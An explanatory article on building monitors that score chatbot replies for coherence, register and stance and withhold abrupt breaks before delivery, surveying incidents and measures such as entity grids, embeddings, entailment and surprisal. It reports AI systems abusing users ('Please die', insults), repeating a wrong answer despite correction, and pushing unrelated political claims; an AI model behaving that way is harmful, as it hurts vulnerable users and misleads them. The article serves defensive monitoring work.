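# Detecting abrupt, incoherent shifts in a chatbot's replies before they are delivered

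## Sudden out-of-place replies and the task of catching them

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude produces its replies with a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its replies nearly always answer the question in the user's language and in much the same tone as earlier replies. Occasionally, a reply is gibberish, switches language mid-sentence, or abuses the user without provocation. After the model generates a reply, there is a gap, usually a short one, in which another program could inspect the reply and hold it back before the user sees it. Computational linguistics offers measures of how well one text follows from another, how formal a text is and what attitude it expresses. Whether such measures could catch the bad replies without also stopping a great many good ones depends first on what the bad ones look like.

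In the best-known example, from November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework. According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework*, Gemini had answered about twenty questions normally when he asked about children raised by their grandparents and the problems of elderly adults. The reply opened "This is for you, human" and closed "You are a stain on the universe. Please die. Please." His sister, sitting next to him, said the same message could push someone who was alone and considering self-harm over the edge. The reason to stop such a reply before delivery is that an apology afterwards would come too late for that reader.

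CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reported Google's explanation that large language models sometimes produce "non-sensical responses" and that this was one of them. That description fits badly, because every sentence of the reply is grammatical and the whole plainly addresses the person reading it. The reply even shares some vocabulary with the homework, since "a burden on society" could appear in an essay on ageing populations. The problem was that it did not follow from the conversation. Gemini already had safety filters, which according to Google prevent disrespectful, violent or dangerous discussions. Google said that the reply violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones, but did not explain how this one had passed the filters. One miss is little evidence of how accurate such filters are in general.

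### Faults in the serving software

Two other well-documented episodes had a different cause. A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word that the software represents as a number. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software, which runs the model on the company's hardware, draws the next token at random in proportion to those probabilities. An arithmetic error at this step can turn the output into nonsense even when nobody has changed the model.

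On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving users incoherent replies. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* described replies that switched between several languages, strung random words together and repeated phrases over and over. One user quoted by Gizmodo noticed that replies would begin normally and then "devolve into nonsense". OpenAI (2024) traced the fault to a bug introduced by an optimisation. On certain configurations of graphics chips, the routines that do the model's calculations gave incorrect results, and the model "chose slightly wrong numbers". About sixteen and a half hours passed between OpenAI's first public notice and its announcement that the fault was resolved.

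Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had a similar problem the following year. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs, one of which put stray characters into replies. On 25 August 2025, a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, caused an error during token generation. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and syntax errors appeared in code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a status notice from the time that mentions "malformed responses" and lists the Opus 4.1 problem as lasting 56.5 hours.

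Anthropic rolled the change back and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, the checks that new software goes through before release. These tests check each release rather than each reply. That suits this type of fault, because a bad configuration corrupts replies for many users until someone repairs it, and finding it early protects all of them. The tests would have done little for the student in Michigan, because a hostile reply that appears once in a very large number of conversations is unlikely to appear in response to the test prompts.

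Tests can miss even serving faults. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting, in part "because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). Privacy controls then kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems, but that would not score every reply. A program could score every reply without an engineer reading the conversation, and a sudden rise in its alarms would point to a fault that no test prompt had exposed.

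### The same failures in 2026

Newer models still produce sudden, out-of-place replies. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reported that in early January 2026 a user of Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, asked for changes to some code and twice within two hours received insults, including "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?" Tencent blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) reported that the company checked its logs and found that the user had done nothing to trigger the reply and that no employee had written it. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had published draft rules that would require providers to prevent their models from generating insulting content.

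A second Yuanbao case followed in February. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that after a man in Xi'an asked for a festive New Year image and revised his prompt several times, Yuanbao replaced the greeting with an obscene insult. Tencent attributed the insult to abnormal outputs in multi-turn interactions. A program that checked only text would have missed the insult if it appeared as lettering in the image.

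On 14 August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra model began to return some malformed replies or "unexpected content", and the incident lasted about ten hours, according to the copy of OpenAI's notice in IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). Five days later users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started to receive what the Grok account called "pure word salad". Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* describes a user who asked for a PDF and received text beginning "match it without your and they two for planets". Сизов's *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (2026) notes that the official status page listed every Grok service as fully operational during the malfunction. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, records that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug and has since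 resolved it. But xAI had not answered reporters' questions, and an explanation from the Grok account is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the company.

### Kinds of abrupt shift

These replies all involve an abrupt shift, which is a break in coherence, register or stance between one model turn and the next that nothing in the conversation calls for. A turn is one message from one party. Coherence is how well a reply follows from the conversation before it. Register is the variety of language suited to a situation, such as formal, chatty or technical, and stance is the attitude a speaker takes towards a claim, a topic or the listener. The incidents fall into five kinds, which differ in how much information a program would need to recognise them.

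Garbled text takes the least context to detect. A program could tell from the reply alone that "Match it without and your they" is wrong in any conversation. The trigger can be very small. AndroidInsider.ru's *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android* (October 2026) discusses a user's report that a single Russian word, the term for a half-formed vertebra, led ChatGPT to fill several screens with nonsense when she wanted a translation.

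A reply in correct Thai or Chinese is still wrong if the conversation is in English, so a program has to know which language the user expects to catch the error. Claude's stray characters are an example of this fault. If the reports are right, so are the Arabic words that some users found in English ChatGPT replies in March 2026. The source for the ChatGPT reports is a minor website, AI Productivity, and OpenAI had not confirmed the fault when the site published its article.

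Off-topic replies can be fluent and in the right language, in which case only comparing the reply with the question would reveal the fault. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review and modified the chatbot, and the company planned to monitor Grok constantly from then on.

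Hostile replies abruptly change the register and stance of a conversation, but they don't always leave its topic. Gemini's message was unrelated to the homework, while "Can't you debug it yourself?" is still about the code. Measuring topic alone would therefore be a poor way to detect hostility.

Self-contradicting replies deny something the model has already asserted. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spells out "seventeen" letter by letter, including all four e's, and says there are three. Each half of the answer sounds normal on its own, so detecting the contradiction requires some understanding of what both halves mean.

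Real cases mix these kinds, and they can begin partway through a reply. In August 2026 allanmartel, a user of the WordPress support forum, posted output from the model Grok 4.5. The output was normal for about four paragraphs before fragments of German and Chinese appeared in the English, so a check of only the opening sentences would have missed them.

Drift, a gradual change over many turns, is a separate problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, showed it clearly in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 26 March the company shipped a change to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive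 until a fix arrived on 10 April. Each turn in such a session may look normal beside the one before it, so a program that looks for sudden breaks would probably miss the decline. An abrupt break can also come late in a long conversation, as Gemini's reply did after some twenty questions.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor, in the sense that matters here, is a program that scores candidate replies and raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. A candidate reply is one that the model has generated, wholly or in part, and that the user has not yet seen. The work runs in four steps:

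1. The monitor receives the conversation so far, *h*, and the candidate reply, *r*.
2. It computes a score *s*(*h*, *r*), which should be high when the reply looks out of place.
3. It compares the score with a threshold *t* and raises an alarm if *s*(*h*, *r*) ≥ *t*.
4. The chatbot's software acts on the alarm. It may withhold the reply, put a stock message in its place, ask the model for another one, or deliver the reply and log the event.

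Regenerating the reply is a natural choice because sampling is random and the second reply may well be coherent. During the Grok episode, the Grok account advised users to regenerate the answer or open a new chat. This often worked, although some people kept getting gibberish after several attempts. When the serving software is at fault, regenerating may not help because the same faulty software produces the second reply.

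The first step is harder when a chatbot displays its reply while the model is still writing it, as many do, because there is no finished text to score. The operator can hold back the whole reply until it is finished, which makes the user wait, or have the monitor score it piece by piece, in which case the first pieces will already be on the screen when a later one triggers the alarm.

Several kinds of tool can produce the score in the second step. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A reply whose embedding is far from the question's may be off topic. Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. A program trained for NLI can check whether a new reply contradicts an earlier one, as "The museum is shut on Mondays" contradicts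 "You can visit the museum any day of the week". A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, such as hostile or not hostile, usually after learning from examples that people have labelled. Most classifiers also give a number for how strongly the text fits the category, which can serve as the score.

One can test a monitor by running it on replies that people have already judged and counting its correct and incorrect classifications. For example, a hypothetical test set might contain 1,000 replies, 100 of them anomalous.

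| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anomalous replies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal replies | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All replies | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of anomalous replies that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of normal replies that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. The flag rate is the share of all replies, anomalous or normal, that it flags, 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are anomalous, 80 out of 125, or 64%.

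Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate either rise or stay the same. Recall reported without the false positive rate is close to worthless, because a monitor that flagged every reply would have a recall of 100%. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of replies that are anomalous, and falls when that share is much lower than the one in ten assumed in the table.

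### Changes that the conversation calls for

A shift counts as abrupt only if nothing in the conversation calls for it, and most of the difficulty of building a monitor comes from that condition. Good replies often change course suddenly. A model chatting cheerfully about chemistry turns curt and formal when the user asks how to make a poison. If a student mentions during a homework session that she wants to die, the right reply drops the homework, takes on a grave tone and offers a crisis line. By a simple measure of topic and tone, that reply could be as far from the turns before it as Gemini's message was.

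Corrections cause a different problem. In the "seventeen" video, the chatbot kept answering "three" despite the user's objections. An NLI check that compared each of these answers with the previous one would have detected no contradiction. If the chatbot had corrected itself, which it never did, the same check would have flagged the correct answer, "four", as a contradiction. Users also explicitly ask for changes, such as a translation, a villain's speech or a blunter edit, and someone who requests a passage in Thai should get Thai characters.

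A company may sometimes intend an abrupt change in its chatbot's replies. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* covers users' complaints in the summer of 2026 that ChatGPT had started to swear in everyday conversations. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться* (2026) suggests that this was probably not a bug and may have resulted from new rules for the model's behaviour and its capacity to adapt to the user, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. For users who did not expect it, the swearing was a break in register. If this explanation is right, a monitor that blocked the swearing would have conflicted with OpenAI's intentions.

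So the monitor cannot score a reply by the size of the change alone. It also has to estimate whether the conversation gave a reason for the change, which is harder to compute. A reply can also be harmful without any abrupt change. In July 2025, Grok posted hateful messages on X. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Grok account attributed them to an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, which it said had led the chatbot to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Those replies matched the preceding posts in topic and tone, so a monitor that checked only for abrupt changes would have let them through.

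## Measuring whether a reply fits the conversation before it

A coherence score measures how well a candidate reply follows from the conversation before it. Researchers built most existing scores for other purposes, such as ordering the sentences of a news summary or comparing chatbots, but any of them could in principle serve as *s*(*h*, *r*) in a monitor. These scores draw on four kinds of evidence: which people and things the reply mentions, how close its overall meaning is to that of earlier turns, whether it follows logically from those turns, and how predictable its wording is given the conversation.

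### Entity continuity

People in a coherent conversation tend to keep mentioning the same people and things. Barbara Grosz, Aravind Joshi and Scott Weinstein made this precise in 1995 with centering theory. The theory ranks the entities in each utterance by prominence, usually with the grammatical subject first and the object second. The centre of the next utterance is the highest-ranked entity that it mentions again. A conversation is easiest to follow when the centre stays the same from one utterance to the next. An utterance that mentions nothing from the one before it has no centre, and the listener has to work out the connection some other way.

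Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata turned the idea into a score with the entity grid. A program finds the noun phrases in each turn and records their grammatical roles in a table, with a row for each turn and a column for each entity. S stands for subject, O for object, X for any other role and a dash for absence. An invented exchange of two turns gives this grid:

| Turn | grandmother | brother | help |
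|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| "My grandmother raised my brother." | S | O | – |
| "Did your grandmother get any help?" | S | – | O |

The program then counts the transitions down each column. This example has three (S to S, O to absent, and absent to O), so each makes up a third of the total. Four possible entries allow 16 possible transitions between two rows. Their shares form a list of 16 numbers, and a classifier learns which lists are typical of coherent text. If the second turn were "The gearbox needs oil", no entity would appear in both rows.

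Cervone and Riccardi (2020), in *Is this Dialogue Coherent?*, give the same idea as a probability. For a dialogue *D* with *m* entities and *n* turns,

score(*D*) ≈ (1 / *mn*) × ∏ *p*(role of *e* in turn *t* | roles of *e* in the previous *k* turns),

where the product runs over every entity *e* and every turn *t*. A dialogue scores well if its entities come and go in the ways that entities usually do.

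The entity grid suits news articles better than chat. Cervone and Riccardi tested it on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between pairs of people discussing an assigned topic. Given a call up to some point, the model had to score the real next turn above a turn from elsewhere, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The grid's accuracy was 36.6% when the false turn came from later in the same call and 39.5% when it came from another call. Accuracy could fall below chance because ties counted as errors, and ties are probably common because many spoken turns, such as "Right", name no entities.

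Accuracy rose considerably when the models also used each turn's dialogue act, meaning its function in the conversation, such as asking a yes-no question or acknowledging what the other person said. The best model was a neural network that combined the entity words, the dialogue acts and the speaker's identity. It reached 75.1% accuracy on false turns from the same call and 77.3% on those from other calls.

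### Embedding similarity

An embedding captures the meaning of a whole reply, so it can connect "grandmother" with "elderly relatives" even though the words differ. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **u** and **v**:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …) / (|**u**| |**v**|),

where |**u**| is the length of **u**, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A monitor needs a score that is high for bad replies, so it would use 1 − cos(**u**, **v**).

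Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, compared this kind of distance with human judgements. Five native English speakers rated chatbot replies in 150 dialogues from Reddit and 150 from film subtitles. The correlation between a reply's distance from the conversation and its rating ranged from −0.15 to −0.40, depending on the embedding method, the dataset and whether the comparison used the last utterance or the last two. People rated more distant replies lower, so the correlations are negative. Even at −0.40, distance accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ratings. Newer embeddings may do better, but they would still measure only topic.

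Psychiatrists have tried the same measure on people. Disorganised speech, in which someone jumps between unconnected ideas, is a symptom of psychosis, and unusually low similarity between consecutive phrases might reveal it early. *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (Bedi et al., 2015) analysed interviews with 34 young people at clinical risk, five of whom later developed psychosis. A classifier that used the lowest similarity between consecutive phrases and two measures of grammar classified all 34 correctly. With only five cases of psychosis, however, the 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to 48%.

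In *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis*, Corcoran and colleagues (2018) trained a similar classifier on 59 people at risk, 19 of whom developed psychosis. It was 83% accurate on that group and 79% accurate on the earlier group of 34. Predicting that nobody in the earlier group would develop psychosis would have been 85% accurate, since 29 of the 34 did not. These classifiers also used a whole interview from each person, whereas a monitor has to assess a single reply.

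### Entailment

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier can estimate whether the conversation entails or contradicts a reply, and the system can flag the reply when the probability of contradiction is high.

Most good replies are neutral in the strict NLI sense. For example, "Ulaanbaatar" neither follows from "What is the capital of Mongolia?" nor contradicts it. Dziri and colleagues therefore adapted the labels to conversation and built 1.1 million training pairs from a set of human chats. They labeled the real next utterance as entailment. For neutral examples, they used random utterances from other conversations and stock phrases such as "I don't know". For contradictions, they strung together random words from the conversation and added genuine contradictions from an existing NLI dataset.

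The better of their two classifiers agreed with labels based on the human ratings 55% of the time on Reddit and 50% on film subtitles, and the other agreed 53% and 46% of the time. Replies in the entailment class tended to get higher ratings than the rest. But Dziri and colleagues found that the classifiers often labelled off-topic replies neutral, and that people rated neutral replies lower than contradictory ones. A monitor that flagged only contradictions would therefore miss many of the replies that people like least. If it used an ordinary NLI classifier and also flagged neutral replies, it would stop the reply "Ulaanbaatar".

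These classifiers date from 2019. A current language model would make fewer labelling errors, but good answers still don't follow logically from questions. Entailment is more useful for detecting changes in stance, where a reply contradicts the chatbot's own earlier claims.

### Predictability

A language model's surprisal at a token *w*ᵢ, given the tokens before it, is

surprisal(*w*ᵢ) = −log₂ *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁),

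measured in bits. A token with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Adding up the surprisal of every token gives the surprisal of the whole reply.

Surprisal alone is a poor guide to coherence because it is high for any reply with rare words in it, including a correct answer that names an obscure drug. A better measure asks how much the conversation helps. For a reply *r* of *n* tokens after a conversation *h*, the gain in predictability per token is

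gain(*h*, *r*) = (1 / *n*) × [log₂ *P*(*r* | *h*) − log₂ *P*(*r*)].

If the user has asked about that drug, its name is much more likely given the conversation than without it, so the gain is large. If the reply is unrelated to the conversation, the gain is close to zero. Any language model can be used to calculate the gain by scoring the reply twice, once with the conversation as context and once without. The probabilities the chatbot assigned while writing the reply are a different signal, since they may be high even when the reply is a mistake.

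The subtraction also helps detect replies that keep repeating a phrase, as ChatGPT's did in February 2024. Each repetition is easy to predict from the last one, so surprisal is low and the reply looks normal. But the conversation contributes almost nothing to that prediction, so the gain is also low, which reveals the fault. The later paragraphs of a long, good reply also have low gain, because they follow mostly from the reply's own earlier paragraphs. A monitor would therefore have to compare each reply with others of similar length. Scoring only the opening would avoid this problem, but it would miss a reply like the Grok 4.5 output that broke down after four normal paragraphs.

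Surprisal responds to breaks in coherence. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models short Dutch stories that ended either coherently or incoherently. In the coherent version of one story, Megan eats a yellow apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. In the incoherent version, she eats a pear the first time, so "again" makes no sense. The models' surprisal at "apple" was higher in the incoherent version, and across two of the experiments surprisal also predicted how long human readers looked at that part of the sentence.

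However, the models were easily misled. When the incoherent story mentioned a green apple that Megan did *not* eat, the final "apple" became less surprising, though still more surprising than in the coherent stories, even though it made no more sense than before. Takmaz and colleagues call this effect a coherence illusion, and human readers are prone to it too. A monitor would therefore rate a bad reply as a somewhat better fit if it reused words from the conversation. The phrase "a burden on society" in Gemini's hostile message may have had this effect.

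### A harmless change of topic

The scores can give conflicting results. Suppose, for example, that early in a conversation a student asks a chatbot to remind her about the bread in the oven when they finish a section of her essay. Many turns later she writes, "That's the section on grandparents finished." The table compares three candidate replies, each ten tokens long. The numbers are invented, and the embeddings have three entries, while real ones have hundreds or thousands. The embedding of the student's last message is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

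| Candidate reply | Embedding | Cosine with last message | Surprisal with no conversation | Surprisal given last message | Surprisal given whole conversation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "The next section could cover the cost of childcare." | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 50 bits | 28 bits | 25 bits |
| "Time to take the bread out of the oven." | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 | 40 bits | 40 bits | 15 bits |
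| "Time to drain the oil from the gearbox now." | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.22 | 45 bits | 46 bits | 46 bits |

Every embedding here has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching components. For the childcare reply it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The gearbox reply is the fault, and its cosine is suitably low at 0.22. But the reminder, which the student asked for, has an even lower cosine of 0.17, so any threshold that flags the gearbox reply also flags the reminder.

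Predictability can distinguish the reminder from the gearbox reply if the scoring model is given the whole conversation. The reminder then gains (40 − 15) / 10 = 2.5 bits per token, the same as the childcare reply, while the gearbox reply gains (45 − 46) / 10 = −0.1. If the model is given only the last message, the reminder's gain drops to zero, almost as low as the gearbox reply's.

Comparing the reply with a long stretch of conversation helps in this case, but it hurts when the user changes the subject. If the student suddenly asks for a pancake recipe, a good reply will be similar to her last message but unlike everything before it, so a similarity score averaged over the whole conversation would count the recipe as a fault. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) points out that much research on long conversations assumes that users never switch to an unrelated topic. The paper tests how well language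 models notice when they do. A monitor could use a language model to detect these switches in the user's messages, and give older turns less weight after one. That would stop it from flagging the recipe but not the bread reminder, because the student asked for the reminder in one of the older turns.

A large language model that reads the entire conversation should handle both cases, but it may also flag problems that don't exist. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) used test conversations in which the user's side was written in advance, so the scripted user could not react to the chatbot. A language model then checked 750 user turns from 30 of these conversations for anything that did not follow sensibly, and flagged 55 (7.3%). One flagged turn came after the chatbot had declined to help plan a trip because of worrying remarks in the user's first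 message. The first author judged none of the 55 jarring enough to affect the conversation.

That is only a rough guide to a monitor's false positive rate. The model was checking users' messages, and its instructions covered "mildly odd" turns as well as jarring ones, so some of the 55 may really have been mildly odd. Even so, a monitor with the same error rate would stop about one in fourteen normal replies.

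### Learning from artificial breaks

Training a classifier to recognise incoherence requires examples of it, and real ones are rare. Researchers therefore usually take conversations between people as coherent examples and alter copies of them to make incoherent ones. The simplest methods shuffle the turns or insert a turn from another conversation.

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Effective Context-Response Matching Model*, describe one version in detail. A program picks a turn *k* at random and replaces it with a random turn from the whole collection. The model reads the damaged conversation, gives each turn *t* a number *a*ₜ, and converts these numbers into probabilities:

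*p*(turn *t* is the replacement) = exp(*a*ₜ) / [exp(*a*₁) + … + exp(*a*ₘ)],

where *m* is the number of turns. Training lowers −log *p*(turn *k* is the replacement), which pushes the model to put its probability on the right turn. The method is cheap because the program already knows which turn it replaced and nobody has to label anything. Xu and colleagues used it as one of four extra exercises for a model that selects replies, and it suits that purpose. It would need changing for a monitor. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the model has to accuse some turn even when nothing is wrong.

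Cervone and Riccardi's training method has a related limitation. It shows the model a real next turn and a false one, and penalises the model unless the real turn scores at least 0.5 higher. The model learns to rank possible replies to the same conversation. But a monitor usually has only one reply, and it must compare its score with a threshold that works for every conversation.

Shuffled and inserted turns also tend to be crude. Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *DEAM*, argued that good chatbots rarely produce completely off-topic turns and that classifiers should learn from subtler errors. Their method first converts each turn into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph in which the nodes are concepts and the links show how they relate, such as who did what to whom. It then edits the graph in one of four ways and has a language model turn the result back into sentences:

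- It copies part of the graph to another place in negated form or with an antonym, so that a speaker contradicts something said earlier.
- It swaps pronouns or nouns, so that "she" becomes "they" or refers to the wrong person.
- It replaces a concept with one from elsewhere in the same conversation, for example "watch" with "listen".
- It deletes questions or details, so that a speaker seems evasive or the next turn answers a question that nobody asked.

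Ghazarian and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on conversations damaged in different ways, then compared its scores with people's coherence ratings of whole conversations. Training on DEAM's edits gave higher correlations than the older methods on both test sets. On 125 conversations, the correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.29 to 0.32 for the older methods. On a harder set of 2,200 conversations with chatbots, it was 0.19, compared with 0.14 to 0.15.

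Classifiers trained on shuffled and inserted turns did no better than guessing on DEAM's edits, whereas the DEAM classifier did fairly well on shuffled and inserted turns. A classifier that is accurate on one kind of artificial break can therefore fail on another. DEAM's conversion to a graph and back also loses some verb tenses and other grammar. Only the incoherent examples go through this conversion, so the classifier may partly learn to detect its traces instead of incoherence.

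DEAM's argument against training on crudely damaged conversations is weaker for a monitor than it was for Ghazarian and colleagues, who wanted to grade the everyday quality of chatbots, where subtle errors matter most. A monitor has to catch gibberish and sudden changes of subject, which are rare but crude, and an inserted turn resembles them more closely than a misplaced pronoun does. Neither kind of training data includes hostile replies like "Please die." DEAM's conversations come from collections whose organisers asked people to avoid profanity and inappropriate remarks, and a turn borrowed from one polite conversation is still polite in another.

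Switchboard Coherence, a dataset that Cervone and Riccardi built for the purpose, provides the best evidence on whether these skills carry over to human judgement. They chose 1,000 points in the Switchboard calls and collected seven candidate next turns for each: the real one, three from later in the same call and three from other calls. Five crowdworkers rated every candidate from 1 (not coherent) to 3 (coherent) after reading one to ten turns of the conversation. Real turns averaged 2.6, those from later in the same call 1.8 and those from other calls 1.4.

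The average ratings are in the expected order, but the "coherent" and "incoherent" labels used in artificial training are only roughly right. A rating of 1.8 is close to 2, which meant "not sure it fits". Real turns also fell short of the top rating, and people do change the subject abruptly on the phone.

Cervone and Riccardi found that candidate replies were rated higher when they mentioned entities that had already come up. Acknowledgements such as "Right" also tended to score well, probably because they fit almost anywhere. Statements of fact or opinion scored worse, since a statement about something new is plainly out of place. Together, these features explained about 41% of the variation in ratings, after adjusting for the number of features.

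The best model's accuracy fell from 77.3% on the artificial test to 61.1% against the human ratings, partly because the second test was harder. Seven candidates make 21 pairs, and in 15 of them both turns are false, so the model often had to decide which of two bad turns was less bad. The artificial test never required this, and a monitor doesn't need to do it either. But the model also picked the candidate that people rated highest only 37% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing. It saw only entities, dialogue acts and the identity of the speaker, because Cervone and Riccardi wanted to isolate their effect, so a model that read the full text should do better.

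### Bi-predictability

A newer proposal would dispense with embeddings and trained classifiers altogether. Hafez and Nazeri (2026), in *Bi-Predictability*, calculate a score from nothing more than how often each token occurs. They divide each exchange into three parts: *S*, the conversation up to and including the user's latest message; *A*, the chatbot's reply; and *S*′, the user's next message. Bi-predictability is then

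*P* = MI(*S*, *A*; *S*′) / [H(*S*) + H(*A*) + H(*S*′)].

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits about a token drawn at random from the text. MI is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *P* is the share of the total uncertainty that the next message has in common with what came before it. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, prove that *P* cannot exceed 0.5. The shared information can be no larger than either H(*S*) + H(*A*) or H(*S*′), and the smaller of these is at most half their sum, which is the total uncertainty.

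To test the measure, Hafez and Nazeri had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, talk to three stronger ones that played the user. Over 3,659 normal turns, *P* averaged 0.275, with a standard deviation of 0.029. In separate conversations, they waited for 30 normal turns and then injected five disruptive messages at fixed points. These were contradictions, changes of topic or non sequiturs like "I had a sandwich yesterday". *P* fell by 29 to 36% after contradictions, by 9 to 21% after changes of topic and by 7 to 20% after non sequiturs. Hafez and Nazeri report that the measure detected all of the disruptions.

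That figure comes from nine tests in total. Hafez and colleagues write of nine out of nine "per condition", but the full breakdown in *Bi-Predictability* lists three tests for each kind of disruption, one for each of the stronger models. The 95% confidence interval extends down to 66% for nine successes out of nine, and down to 29% for three out of three. Cosine similarity and a language model that rated each reply also scored nine out of nine, so these results are not evidence that bi-predictability is more accurate than either. Its advantage is that counting tokens takes very little computation.

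In each test, Hafez and Nazeri counted a disruption as detected if the average score of the five disrupted turns differed from the average of the 30 normal ones by a statistically significant amount. A monitor, however, has to judge one turn at a time. Neither paper gives a false positive rate for single turns of conversation, but the reported effect sizes allow a rough estimate of how many disrupted turns a monitor would catch. The average scores of disrupted and normal turns differed by 1.26 to 6.99 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 35% of disrupted turns at the smallest difference and nearly all of them at the largest.

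A more basic obstacle is that *P* depends on the user's next message, which does not exist until the user has read the reply. Bi-predictability could therefore reveal that a conversation has gone wrong, but only after the reply responsible has been delivered. The disruptions also appear to have been in the messages sent to the small model rather than in its replies, so the tests did not cover the fault that a monitor is supposed to catch.

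The calculation itself raises a further doubt. Hafez and Nazeri obtain the mutual information as H(*S*, *A*) + H(*S*′) − H(*S*, *A*, *S*′), and they estimate each joint entropy by pooling all the tokens into one bag and counting them. After 30 turns the bag holds thousands of tokens, and another forty words hardly change its entropy. H(*S*, *A*, *S*′) is then almost equal to H(*S*, *A*), the two cancel, and the mutual information is roughly H(*S*′), the entropy of the next message on its own. *P* becomes approximately

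H(*S*′) / [H(*S*) + H(*A*) + H(*S*′)],

which falls when the next message is short or repetitive, whatever it is about. One of their own results fits this explanation. The difference H(*S*, *A*, *S*′) − H(*S*, *A*), which they tested as a separate signal, should stay near zero if the two terms cancel, and it detected only one disruption in nine.

Hafez and Nazeri tried to rule out an effect of length by keeping the injected messages to about 40 words each. This control works only if the ordinary messages were about as long. If they were longer, *P* would have dropped at every injection even if the injected messages had been on topic.

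## Models trained or prompted to spot a dialogue breakdown

A classifier can learn from real chatbot replies that people have judged, rather than from shuffled turns and edited meaning graphs, which only approximate chatbots' mistakes. The main source of these judgements is the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, a series of research competitions that began in 2015. A dialogue breakdown is a chatbot reply after which annotators judge that the user cannot smoothly continue the conversation.

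### The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge

Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, in *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*, describe the first round. People chatted in Japanese with a chatbot, and 30 crowdworkers gave each chatbot turn in the test set one of three labels:

- Not a breakdown: it is easy to continue the conversation.
- Possible breakdown: it is difficult to continue smoothly.
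- Breakdown: it is difficult to continue.

In one example, the chatbot says that shopping alone is nice and soon after that shopping with somebody is fun. Competing programs could use the conversation only up to and including the turn being judged, because the organisers wanted to help chatbots avoid breakdowns rather than recover from them. A monitor has the same information when it scores a candidate reply.

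Later rounds added English. Ng, Ghassemi and colleagues won the English track of the fifth round with 73.9% accuracy. Their paper, *Improving Dialogue Breakdown Detection with Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), reports that 15 people labelled each English turn. *A Semi-supervised Learning Approach with Two Teachers to Improve Breakdown Identification* (Lin and Ng, 2022) reports that 15 to 30 people labelled each turn in the Japanese training data.

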